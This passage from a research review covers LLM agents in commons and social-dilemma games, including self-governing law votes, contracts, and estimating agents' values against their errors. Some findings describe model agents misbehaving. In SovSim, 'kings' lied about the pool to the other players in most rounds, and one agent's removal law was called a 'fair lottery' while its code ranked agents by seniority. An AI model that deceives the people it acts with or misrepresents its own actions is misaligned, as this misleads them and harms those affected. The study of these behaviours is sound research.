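The closest experiment, *Kant-Q* (2026), uses agents without language. Five simple learning programs fish GovSim's lake, each choosing among eight catch sizes. When the reward was the group's total, the programs learned how much the group should take but not how to divide it. Catches were unequal (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfectly equal), and in 16 per cent of cases an agent took more than its sustainable share. The Kantian alternative learns a single catch size for all five agents. With this method, each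 agent caught 120 tons over the year, the most the lake allows with equal shares. But the agents didn't have to predict one another's choices, because they couldn't choose differently. Five separately trained language models would still have to do so, and a single catch size might not be right for bosses and workers, as in Borah's simulation, rather than equals.

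## Agents that write and vote on their own rules

Moral training tries to change what an agent wants, but a group can also change its own rules, as the users of Ostrom's long-lasting commons did. Gupta and colleagues' villagers could vote for a policy but were free to ignore it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) makes the vote binding. In GovSim-SelfGovern, its extension of GovSim, agents write laws as short computer programs, and any law that a majority approves runs automatically in every later round.

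### Three lakes, one of them too small

Five copies of one model share a lake for up to twelve rounds. As in GovSim, the lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles, up to the lake's capacity. But each agent needs 7 tons a round to live. An agent that catches less must make up the difference from its savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game permanently. The three regimes differ only in what happens to the lake's capacity.

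| Regime | Lake's capacity (tons) | Most the lake can replace per round | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 |
| No slack | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 at the end, 35 on average | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 at the end | 35 |

Under fatal scarcity, the lake can indefinitely feed four agents, who need exactly 28 tons, but not five. If agents can save surplus fish, as the no-slack regime seems to require, perfect harvesting would feed all five for nine rounds and still leave a full lake for four, so the group doesn't have to act at once.

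In each round, the agents harvest fish and then discuss what to do. Each agent may then propose one law, which can change catch limits, penalties, savings, a shared treasury or the group's membership. A checking program runs the proposal on a copy of the village and rejects it if, for example, it creates fish from nothing. The agent then has two chances to fix a rejected proposal. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, such as "REMOVED from the game" beside an agent's name, but not the law's code.

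A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent wrote one such law under fatal scarcity. It applies when the stock falls below 28 tons, half the lake's capacity. To find how many agents the lake can support, the program subtracts 14 from the stock, divides by 7 and rounds down, with a minimum of one. It then removes the rest. Below 28 tons, the result is always one. The law is described as a "fair lottery", but the code ranks agents by how long they have been in the game. All five had been there from the start, so their order in the program's list determined who stayed.

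The ballot listed four of the five agents for removal, including its author. The law passed by three votes to two, with three of the listed agents voting for it and the agent not listed voting against it.

### What self-government changed

Rehm tested two models from each of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash, and Mistral's Large 3 and Small 4. In every regime, each model played five runs with law-making and five without, for 40 runs per condition. The groups without laws could still talk, so they serve as the GovSim baseline. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

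| Regime | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| No slack | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Rehm calls this outcome intact-community survival, but the measure leaves out members whom the group removes on purpose. The only village that succeeded under fatal scarcity had voted to keep one fisherman out of five.

The gain of 22.5 points under abundance is uncertain. Its p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.211 after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for nearly half of the net gain, succeeding in none of five runs without laws and four of five with them, while Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws.

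Mistral Large 3 never succeeded, even under abundance. Without laws, all five of its runs lasted twelve rounds and the group never took more than the lake could replace, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were still in the game at the end. The others had starved even though the lake could have fed them all, much like Gupta and colleagues' altruistic villagers. Laws didn't solve this problem.

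### Laws to remove a member

When fish ran short, the agents readily thought of removing someone but almost never voted for it. Their 2,171 proposals fared as follows across the three regimes.

| Kind of law | Share of proposals (%) | Share that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6 | 35.4 |
| Help for members in need | 29.5 | 23.4 |
| Removal, with the victims named on the ballot | 16.9 | 1.6 |
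| Removal that would happen only in a later crisis | 4.5 | 7.1 |

Rehm tried three changes to find out what was limiting the groups under fatal scarcity. Letting the agents reason at length raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The agents passed 62 per cent of their proposals, up from 24 per cent, and all eleven successful groups removed members. Reasoning helped these agents agree on measures that saved some of them, whereas reasoning models free-rode in the public goods games.

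Groups whose treasury started with 100 tons had the same success rate, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass laws to share out the fish. With food to distribute, they seldom proposed removing anyone.

The third change let one agent enact laws alone. Every removal bill then passed, yet only 15 per cent of runs succeeded. Agents with this power enacted fewer laws than groups that voted, so it is unclear whether the power helped or hurt.

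### Is refusing to exile someone a failure?

The argument for removing a member is that the small lake can support four agents but not five, so all five may die if none is removed. When groups could make laws under fatal scarcity, an average of 0.45 agents were alive after twelve rounds. An agent that gave every member's survival equal weight, including its own, should accept the loss of one.

But many people would reject a rule that lets a majority expel a member who has done nothing wrong to benefit the rest. A voter who rejects it for this reason may still understand the arithmetic. A fair lottery would partly answer the objection, since everyone would face the same risk, but the law described above called for a lottery that was never held.

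Many of the rejected bills were also bad on either view. Of the 118 bills under fatal scarcity that named victims, 91 would have removed at least two agents, although a full lake could feed four. Some groups may already have overfished so much that removing one agent was no longer enough, but a voter could reasonably have asked for a milder bill.

The refusals were inconsistent, which makes them harder to defend. Rehm tested their consistency with 5,760 separate ballots on a single law that removes one named agent, adding a different note to the prompt in each condition. The table gives the percentage of votes in favour.

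| Note in the prompt | Own removal, under fatal scarcity | Another agent's removal, all regimes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 50.0 |
| The removed agent leaves unharmed | 42.5 | 51.2 |
| The removed agent will not survive | 22.5 | 39.6 |
| Removal requires a proven violation and a prior warning | 13.8 | 22.5 |
| Members have a duty to the community | 91.2 | 56.2 |
| Your own survival comes first | 2.5 | 62.9 |

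Telling agents that the victim would be fine made almost no difference to their willingness to remove others. It should have made them much more willing if they objected to exile because it harms the victim. The note about a proven violation had a much larger effect, which could reflect respect for fair procedure. However, the note also said that removal was permitted only under those conditions, so a yes vote would have broken the rules, and the agents may just have been following them.

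Under fatal scarcity, a third of the ballots accepted the voter's own removal without any prompting, which is hard to reconcile with pure selfishness. The duty note raised this share to 91 per cent, but it also called removal a virtue when the group's survival required it and promised that sacrifice would "be rewarded at the end of the game". Rehm therefore treats the result as an upper limit on the effect of framing.

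In the live games, agents were much more willing to remove others than themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for removal bills it had written 85 per cent of the time when the ballot named another agent and 3 per cent when it named Qwen's own agent. Almost all the bills were programs that didn't name specific agents, so an agent often learned only from the ballot that its own bill would remove it.

Approval also depended on when a law would take effect, which Rehm varied for a law that one group had passed. When the law would remove a named agent immediately, 8 per cent of voters approved it. When it would remove someone only if the stock later fell to 10 tons or less, 55 per cent did. Most voters who saw the deferred law mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they hadn't overlooked it. A careful voter could also tell who was at risk, because the deferred law came with a list of catches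 and savings. This weakens the defence that a general rule for a crisis that may never come is different from expelling Kate today.

The models reported an ethical concern on over 90 per cent of the 5,760 ballots. The ballot question, whether they saw "any morally relevant cost", encourages a yes. But the answers are somewhat informative, because in the timing experiment the models reported a concern on 93 per cent of ballots for an immediate removal and 39 per cent for a similar law that helped the same agent.

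The agents' refusals therefore don't look like a settled moral principle, though many individual votes were defensible. They also don't show that the agents cared only about themselves. An agent could sensibly reject a bill that removed three people and expect a better one next round. If enough agents did so, the result would be a coordination failure in which the lake ran out before they agreed.

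### Contracts work better than reputations

A law binds everyone once a majority approves it, but well-meaning agents may also need arrangements that let them rely on each other without a vote. Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of arrangement in *CoopEval*. They told their agents to maximise their own points, so the results show what the arrangements can do for selfish players.

With repetition, the same partners play together each time, and there is an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. With reputation, partners change every round, but agents can see what their new partner did before. With mediation, agents may hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. With contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. The agents propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use.

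In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 3 points and the cooperator earns nothing. If the players sign a contract that requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2 points, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and cooperating with a defector earns 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Any payment above 1 point would have this effect.

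A mediator can achieve something similar by cooperating on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defecting on behalf of the delegating player if only one does. A defector then cannot exploit a player who delegates.

The other games were the three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and both receive the lower one, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so careful reasoning leads both to name $2.

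Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They paired the models in every combination, with three repetitions each. In the next table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulation in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

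| Arrangement | All models equally common (%) | After users switch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, including the record of past partners | 23 | |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32 | |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

In theory, cooperation by everyone is a stable outcome under all of these arrangements, but so is defection by everyone, and players who could do well together may still expect each other to defect. Once both players have signed a contract like the one above, neither has to guess what the other will do, which may be why contracts worked best. Usually, one agent capable of writing a good contract was enough, because the others could recognise a good proposal and vote for it.

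Reputation worked poorly because the models did not reward partners for good records. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Cooperation also became slightly rarer when records were longer or future rounds were more likely, although more future rounds should make a good reputation more valuable.

Willis and colleagues found that copying higher earners eliminated most prosocial agents. Under repeated play, mediation and contracts, the same kind of competitive pressure on users favoured cooperation, because cooperating had become profitable. The agents' stated reasons were mostly about their own payoffs.

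Being kind could still lower an agent's payoff under a contract. Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", earned 56 per cent of the cooperative payoff. Gemini without reasoning earned 114 per cent, which is possible only if other players earn less than the cooperative payoff. A contract needs something to enforce the payments, and a mediator has to follow its published plan. These arrangements can help sellers fix prices as easily as they can help people protect a shared resource, and Tewolde and colleagues warn of collusion.

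### One agent with more power

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, the players were equals and a contract needed everyone's consent. In SovSim, Borah gave one agent power that the others couldn't refuse. The design follows a laboratory experiment that Ostrom ran with James Cox and James Walker. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. Each earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

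When the agents are equals, all four choose at the same time, and each can take at most $30. A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the workers took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In a fourth version, the king first announces how much is in the pool, and the peasants see only that announcement. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. Each figure comes from five runs.

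| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Borah replaced the names "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels, the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed, which suggests that the models weren't playing tyrants because of the names.

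A selfish king could have earned more by being patient. If the peasants take $45 between them, $75 is left. A king who takes it all earns $25 and ends the game. If he takes $15 instead, he earns $20 and the pool grows back to $120, so he is ahead after two rounds if the peasants keep doing the same. In the surviving runs that Borah plots, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the last round and then took a large share, which is consistent with foresight as well as kindness.

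As king, GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent of what remained, and its pools collapsed after a single round. Yet the model chose a sustainable amount every time in a separate test of 50 questions. Borah concludes that the powerful agent's behaviour caused the collapses, not failures of reasoning. But the king also ruined himself, so the model was reasoning badly in the sense that it didn't use what it could calculate when asked.

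Human kings in the laboratory took $18.16 on average, while GPT-4o took $17.40 on its first move and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60 on its first move. The people played only once, so they had no future pool to protect and more reason to take everything.

Kings who could lie about the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating its size so that the peasants would take less. Human annotators judged GPT-4o's reasoning as king to be prosocial in 90 per cent of samples from the ordinary version and 50 per cent from the version where it could misreport the pool, with about ten samples for each figure. In a separate test, o4-mini spotted every false announcement, but the pool still collapsed in all of its runs. The peasants couldn't talk to each other, punish the king or vote him out, so they could do little with what they knew.

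### Unfair rules weaken goodwill

Unequal treatment may also change how much agents want to help. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 104 agents personalities and asked how willing they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, to do things such as volunteer, donate or recycle. The preprint, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (2025), reports that willingness fell by 25 to 32 per cent when some agents received recognition or benefits for good deeds and others got none for the same deeds, and by 19 to 23 per cent when some had to bear a heavier burden for the same act. These figures come from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

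The researchers then treated a fifth of the agents unfairly and let connected agents see each other's answers over 30 rounds. By the tenth round, most agents in the network reported feeling unfairly treated, and willingness had also fallen among agents the policy didn't directly affect. Those agents may have resented the unfairness or merely copied their neighbours' lower scores.

The scores measure stated intentions, and the agents gave up nothing by helping. This matters because Huynh and colleagues' models could say when a payment was worthwhile and then not act on that answer. If the drop also appears in behaviour, though, how much weight an agent gives to others' interests depends partly on how the rules treat that agent. Agents with the same initial goodwill could then sustain a lake under one set of rules but not another.

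Zhou and colleagues also tested whether agents would pay to uphold fairness between strangers. One player divided $30 with another, and the agent could spend some of its own $10 to wipe out the divider's earnings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o usually punished unfair splits and spared fair ones, and they punished the most unfair splits more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits almost regardless of the cost, whereas Qwen-2.5 rarely punished anyone. A village of Qwen-2.5 agents might therefore agree on a good rule but fail to enforce it, unless a program does so for them, as in GovSim-SelfGovern.

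## Estimating an agent's values separately from its decision errors

Neither the catches in GovSim nor Piatti and colleagues' arithmetic tests could show whether the agents cared too little about one another or reasoned badly. Abels and colleagues treat this as an estimation problem. Their Preference-Behavior Model combines a formula for what an agent values with a formula for how it fails to act on those values. They then look for the weights and error rates that best predict a long series of the agent's choices.

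The agents ran on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, mid-sized open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each agent played a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma and a commons. Each game had one partner and lasted one to five rounds. Both players received 10 tokens a round and decided how many to contribute or, in the commons, to spend on harvesting. The partner was a script, and the prompt disclosed its rule, such as always playing 5 or copying the agent's last move. The agent never had to guess what its partner would do, so the design largely rules out coordination failure.

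The players' choices also change an environmental score that doesn't add to anyone's payoff. In some versions of the public goods game, contributing helps the partner but harms the environment, so an agent can't help both.

Before playing, each agent received one of 24 persona instructions or none. These are longer than the single adjectives that Willis and colleagues used. One describes someone who cares only about their own payoff, another someone who gives equal weight to their own payoff and other people's, and a third someone who cares only about the environment. Several describe a preference for inequality.

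### Four weights and five kinds of error

The formula for the agent's values is

*U* = 1/10 × { *m* × [(1 − *a*) × own tokens + *a* × partner's tokens] − *q* × gap + *e* × environmental score }

The gap is the absolute difference between the two players' tokens. The weights *m* (tokens), *q* (inequality) and *e* (environment) add to 1, ignoring the sign of *q*. An agent that likes inequality has a negative *q*. The altruism share *a* divides the concern for tokens between the players. An agent with *a* = 0 cares only about its own tokens, and one with *a* = 0.5 counts both players' tokens equally, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the simpler model of a prosocial agent.

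The second formula allows for five departures from perfect play:

- *Precision* (β) is how reliably the agent picks the option it values most. At zero it picks at random.
- *Discounting* (δ) is how much the next round counts relative to the current one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally).
- *One-step planning* (ω) is the probability that the agent ignores later rounds altogether when it makes a given decision.
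- *Repetition* (*b*) is a pull towards the agent's previous choice, or away from it if *b* is negative.
- *Lapses* (ε) are choices made at random, whatever the options are worth.

Together they give the probability of each of the 11 options:

*P* = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × *P*_full + ω × *P*_one] + ε/11

*P*_full is the probability that the agent picks the option if it looks ahead to the end of the game, and *P*_one is the probability if it looks only at the current round. Each is proportional to exp(β × value of the option), with *b* added to the exponent for the option the agent chose last time. With a precision β of 20, a selfish agent is about seven times as likely to pick an option as one that earns it a token less.

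For every model, persona and game, the researchers collected up to 1,400 playthroughs of 500 scenarios. They ran 100 of the scenarios ten times each, because measuring the noise in an agent's behaviour requires repeats. They then searched for the values of all nine quantities that were most probable given the observed choices and their prior assumptions.

### Two reasons for the same catch

Suppose an agent and its partner share a stock for two rounds. The stock starts at its maximum of 25 units, and 5 units grow back after each round. Each token a player spends on harvesting removes one unit. When the stock is full, each token spent earns 8.2 tokens, minus 0.3 for every token the two players spend between them. The 8.2 shrinks in proportion to the stock. The agent knows that its partner will spend 6 tokens in each round. All these values come from the study's list of settings.

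The table shows what the players earn for four of the agent's possible first moves. The two-round columns assume that the agent's second move maximizes that column's earnings.

| Tokens spent in round 1 | Agent's earnings, round 1 | Both players' earnings, round 1 | Agent's earnings, both rounds | Both players' earnings, both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 52.4 | 41.4 | 111.7 |
| 3 | 23.5 | 60.5 | 47.4 | 109.4 |
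| 6 | 31.6 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 103.2 |
| 9 | 34.3 | 60.5 | 48.0 | 93.2 |

An agent that values both players' tokens equally and looks ahead spends nothing, because the partner alone removes more than grows back. A selfish agent that looks ahead spends 6, and so does an agent that values both players' tokens equally but looks only at the current round. The pair loses 8.5 tokens either way, and the first move doesn't show whether the agent's values or its reasoning caused the loss.

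The second move is more informative. It is the last move, so looking ahead no longer matters, and the stock has fallen to 18 units. The selfish agent now spends 5 tokens and the short-sighted altruist spends 2. An agent that spends 6 again fits neither description well and may be repeating its first move.

Changing the rules also separates the selfish agent from the short-sighted altruist. If the game had only one round, the selfish agent would spend 9 tokens and the altruist 6. If 10 units grew back instead of 5, the selfish agent would reduce its first-round spending to 4 tokens, because the stock would then recover fully and it could harvest more in the second round. The altruist would still spend 6. Abels and colleagues varied both the number of rounds and the regrowth, so their data include choices of this kind.

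A few such choices would not be enough, because the agents are noisy. The selfish agent loses only 0.14 tokens over the two rounds by opening with 7 instead of 6. With a precision of 20, it would choose 6 only about 1.3 times as often as 7.

When an agent's choices could reflect either selfishness or short-sightedness, the researchers' starting assumptions favour selfishness. The researchers treat every altruism share as equally likely, so a share below 0.2 has a starting probability of 20 per cent. But they assume that agents usually plan ahead, so the starting probability that an agent ignores the future in more than 80 per cent of its decisions is only 0.16 per cent. A large set of choices can outweigh these assumptions, but a small or ambiguous one would make a short-sighted altruist look selfish.

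### Most instructions took effect

A short persona paragraph was enough to move these models from near-complete selfishness to near-complete altruism, at least while they knew what their partner would do. The altruism share estimated from the games averaged 0.05 when the models were told to disregard the partner's payoff and 0.93 when they were told to care only about that payoff.

The estimates were less accurate for personas with intermediate priorities. The estimated token weight averaged 0.47 for personas that gave tokens a third of the total weight and 0.48 for personas that gave them half. The estimates also depended on the game. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the commons.

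The agents may have followed the instruction despite the estimate of 0.42. In the commons, harvesting less protects the stock and often raises the agent's own earnings, so an environmentalist and a selfish planner may make the same choice. If the choices contained no information about the agents' values, the estimate would stay near its starting average of one-third, which is not far from 0.42.

The next table shows the correlation between the estimated and instructed weights for each model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the instructions. The last column comes from a separate set of questionnaire-style tests.

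| Model | Games | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Muse followed the instructions least closely in play. It was also the least consistent, because estimates of its altruism from the public goods game correlated less with those from its other two games than with its instructions. These correlations partly reflect how extreme many of the personas were, since a method can easily tell a purely selfish agent from a purely altruistic one and still miss a smaller difference.

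### Generous in tests, selfish in play

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 tests outside any game, some of which the researchers designed themselves. The social tests resemble the dictator game, and in the environmental tests the model can give up tokens for an environmental cause. The researchers analysed the answers with the same value formula so that they could compare the results directly with those from the games.

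Without a persona, all three models had an altruism share of about one half in the tests, as if a token for someone else were worth as much as one of their own. Their estimated share was close to zero in every game. Their estimated concern for the environment was also strong in the tests, but much weaker in the games and almost absent in the commons.

To check whether the models meant well but planned badly, the researchers looked only at final rounds, where planning can't matter. The models still earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted in all three games. Because the partner's rule was also known, this is some of the most direct evidence that a model's default conduct in a social dilemma can reflect its values and not only its reasoning.

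This evidence isn't conclusive, however. The models may have played to win, as the free-riding reasoning models perhaps did. A model may also have treated its partner as part of the game's setup, with no interests worth protecting, because the prompt said the partner followed a fixed rule. In either case, the low altruism share would reflect how the model understood its task, which the persona results show a few sentences can easily change.

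### Predicting choices the model had not seen

A formula with nine adjustable parameters can fit almost any set of choices, so Abels and colleagues fitted theirs to three-quarters of the scenarios and used it to predict the choices in the rest. It did better than a version that assumed the instructed values and perfect planning. It also did better than a version that assumed the instructed values but estimated the errors, so some of the departures from the instructions were not just errors, and they recurred in new scenarios. A version that estimated the values but assumed nearly error-free planning did worse on likelihood and accuracy, which suggests that errors shaped the choices too.

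The researchers also used the values and error rates estimated in one game to predict choices in another, without any adjustment. These predictions usually matched the exact choice at least as often as those of a perfect planner that followed the persona's instructions. They were slightly less accurate than the planner's for Qwen in the commons and for Muse's public goods choices when predicted from its commons choices. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games, possibly because that dilemma combines a personal cost with the prevention of a shared loss.

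The perfect-planner model is a weak baseline on some of the measures. It gives almost no probability to any choice except the one it ranks best, so a model that allows for errors will assign higher probabilities to what noisy agents do. Comparing the models' exact guesses is fairer, and on that comparison the model that allows for errors had a smaller advantage.

Abels and colleagues tested two-player games with scripted partners who announced their rules, which limits what their method can explain. If an agent had to guess what its partner would do, a wrong guess could look like a selfish value, as the researchers acknowledge. The fishermen in GovSim faced four partners whose first catches they couldn't predict, so the method would need a third formula, for expectations, before it could explain why those lakes emptied. Even with known partners, the researchers don't claim that their estimates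 are the only possible way to separate values from errors.

They also chose which values an agent could have, and their formula has no term for keeping a promise, repaying a kindness or punishing a cheat. In MoralSim, an agent honestly reported its earnings to a partner who was cheating it. The formula would make such an agent look like an altruist, although it may only have been honouring its contract. The formula also treats falling behind and getting ahead as the same kind of inequality, but many people mind one more than the other.

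### How impatient a selfish agent would have to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made a similar comparison for the groups that drained a shared energy reserve. Their agents had instructions to protect only their own supply, so the study can't measure concern for others. But patient selfish agents would have kept the reserve going, so the study can show how impatient selfish agents would have to be to behave as the models did.

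The researchers calculated two benchmarks. In both, an agent loses one point for each kilowatt-hour it has to buy from the grid and half a point for each kilowatt-hour of demand it switches off. In the planner's benchmark, all four agents follow the single policy that minimises the group's losses. In the open-access benchmark, each agent minimises its own losses, given what the other three do. Both benchmarks depend on a discount factor, which works like δ above. A loss ten rounds away counts for 60 per cent of an immediate one at a discount factor of 0.95, and for 35 per cent at 0.90.

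The table gives the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve fell below the level at which it regrows fastest. The gap is a percentage of that level, averaged over the run.

| | Demand 10% above peak regrowth | Demand 20% above peak regrowth |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish agents, 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish agents, 0.90 | 35.6 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2 | 39.4 |
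| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 24.1 | 45.5 |
| Grok-4.3 | 35.5 | 57.6 |

The planner's zeros show that the agents could have avoided the depletion. Selfish agents would also have avoided it with a discount factor of 0.94 or more. Grok's groups behaved almost exactly like selfish agents with a factor of 0.90, Gemini's like those with a factor between 0.90 and 0.91, and GPT's like those with a factor between 0.91 and 0.92. This impatience hurt the agents themselves. At the higher demand, 29 of the 30 groups effectively emptied the reserve, and they had to buy more than 93 per cent of their grid electricity in the second half of the run.

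We cannot tell what went wrong inside the agents from a discount factor chosen to match a group's result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve renews itself, or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same path.

With more reasoning effort, Gemini's gap in the higher-demand condition fell from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent, which suggests that much of its depletion was a reasoning failure. GPT's and Grok's gaps did not shrink.

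The benchmarks are approximate because they cover only agents that contribute, switch off and request fixed fractions in every round, and because they are calculated for a game that never ends, whereas the real runs stopped after 24 rounds without warning. A selfish agent that adjusted its requests to the reserve level might have behaved differently from the one in the calculation.

### The pull of a number already filled in

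The five errors in the Preference-Behavior Model don't include a language model copying a number from its prompt. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, measured how strong this tendency can be. Seven models made a single choice in each of two four-player games. In the commons game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens, and each token is worth 2.3 points minus 0.025 for every token the group takes. The group earns the most if everyone takes 11 or 12. Selfish players who expect each other to be selfish take about 18 each. If everyone takes 26, each token has a negative value.

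In the second game, the players lose their contributions unless they give 60 tokens between them.

The researchers added a line to the prompt giving a number, such as 26, as the player's choice this round, followed by a sentence that let the model change it. They then compared how likely the model was to choose that number with and without the added line. The table shows the average increase in percentage points.

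| Sentence after the filled-in number | Commons | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| The value is pre-selected, and you can change it | 53 | 41 |
| The value has been pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
| The value is shown by default, and you should select whatever you prefer | 42 | 15 |
| The system suggests the value, and you should choose your preferred number | 70 | 32 |

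The defaults' pull was much weaker when the sentence emphasised the model's freedom to choose, and in the commons this applied to generous defaults as much as harmful ones. Small changes in wording also reversed the behaviour of individual models. Qwen3.5-9B's probability of choosing 26 was 27 per cent after the first sentence, 90 per cent after the second and zero after the third. GPT-5.4 followed the defaults readily in the commons but almost never in the contribution game, while Llama 3.3 did the opposite.

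Suppose a researcher infers a player's values from its choices, assuming that the player expects the other three to take as much as it does. A player who takes 11 tokens then appears to value a point for someone else at about 1.1 times a point of its own. A player who takes 26 appears to value it at about −0.5, as if it would give up its own points to make the others worse off. Both players could be the same model, copying whichever number the prompt contained.

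Abels and colleagues had no pre-filled numbers in their games, but they used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona. Their estimates could shift under another wording, which they say they haven't tested. In the study of defaults, Montero-Porras and colleagues could use only models whose developers reveal the probability of each answer, which excluded Claude and Gemini. They also turned off reasoning in the GPT models, and a model that works through the payoffs first might be harder to sway.

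### From games to teamwork

An accurate estimate of a model's values in a game would be of limited use if those values didn't carry over to other work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters play six games. They then gave the same models a research task. Four teams of two or three agents analysed an invented dataset in turn and wrote a joint report, all drawing on one budget for the text they read and wrote. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

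The next table shows the difference in each grade associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the behaviour on the left, after adjusting for the model's size, its benchmark scores and the conditions of the run.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the least diligent player sets the reward | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Contributions to avert a shared loss | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
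| Tokens taken to improve one's own work for the team | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| Tokens taken from a shared pool | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 |
| The same, when players can punish each other | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| Contributions to one's own group | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's conduct in games predicts its performance in a team, but their table gives little support to the simpler idea that cooperative models make better colleagues. Models that contributed more to their own group wrote reports that were graded higher but were less accurate and less complete. Taking more from the shared pool was associated with much higher quality when players couldn't punish each other, and much lower quality when they could. An effect of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 is implausibly large. Large effects with opposite signs often appear when two measures are so similar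 that the calculation can't separate their effects.

Only the tokens taken for team production lowered all three grades, and taking them isn't clearly selfish. In that game, each player's quality is the number of tokens they take divided by 10. A group's output is the product of its five players' qualities, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the pool empties. If all ten players in the two groups take 6 tokens each, both groups reach their target and each player gains 14 tokens. If they all take 5, both groups fail and each player loses 5. Players who take 10 succeed but waste 4 tokens each. So taking more tokens can be a sensible investment or a waste, depending on how many a player was already taking.

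The evidence is also thinner than the 3,473 sets of runs suggest. Each model's conduct in the games is the same in all its runs, so there are only 41 profiles from which to estimate the effects of six games and five measures of ability. The paper's formula has no separate term for other differences between models, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The paper reports an association and does not claim causation.

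The research task was also a poor test of selfishness. An agent could waste the common budget, but no agent had a private payoff to protect at the others' expense. A model that free-rides when it would gain from doing so might still work well in such a team.

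## Arguments about whether good values are enough

Abels and colleagues told their agents exactly what their partner would do, so the agents never had to coordinate. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan studied the reverse case, in which everyone has good values and coordination is the only difficulty. He mainly criticized act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. He argued that people can all follow this rule perfectly and still get a worse result than they could have had.

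### Two agents and two buttons

In Regan's example, two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. Neither can influence what the other does. The table gives the total value of each outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

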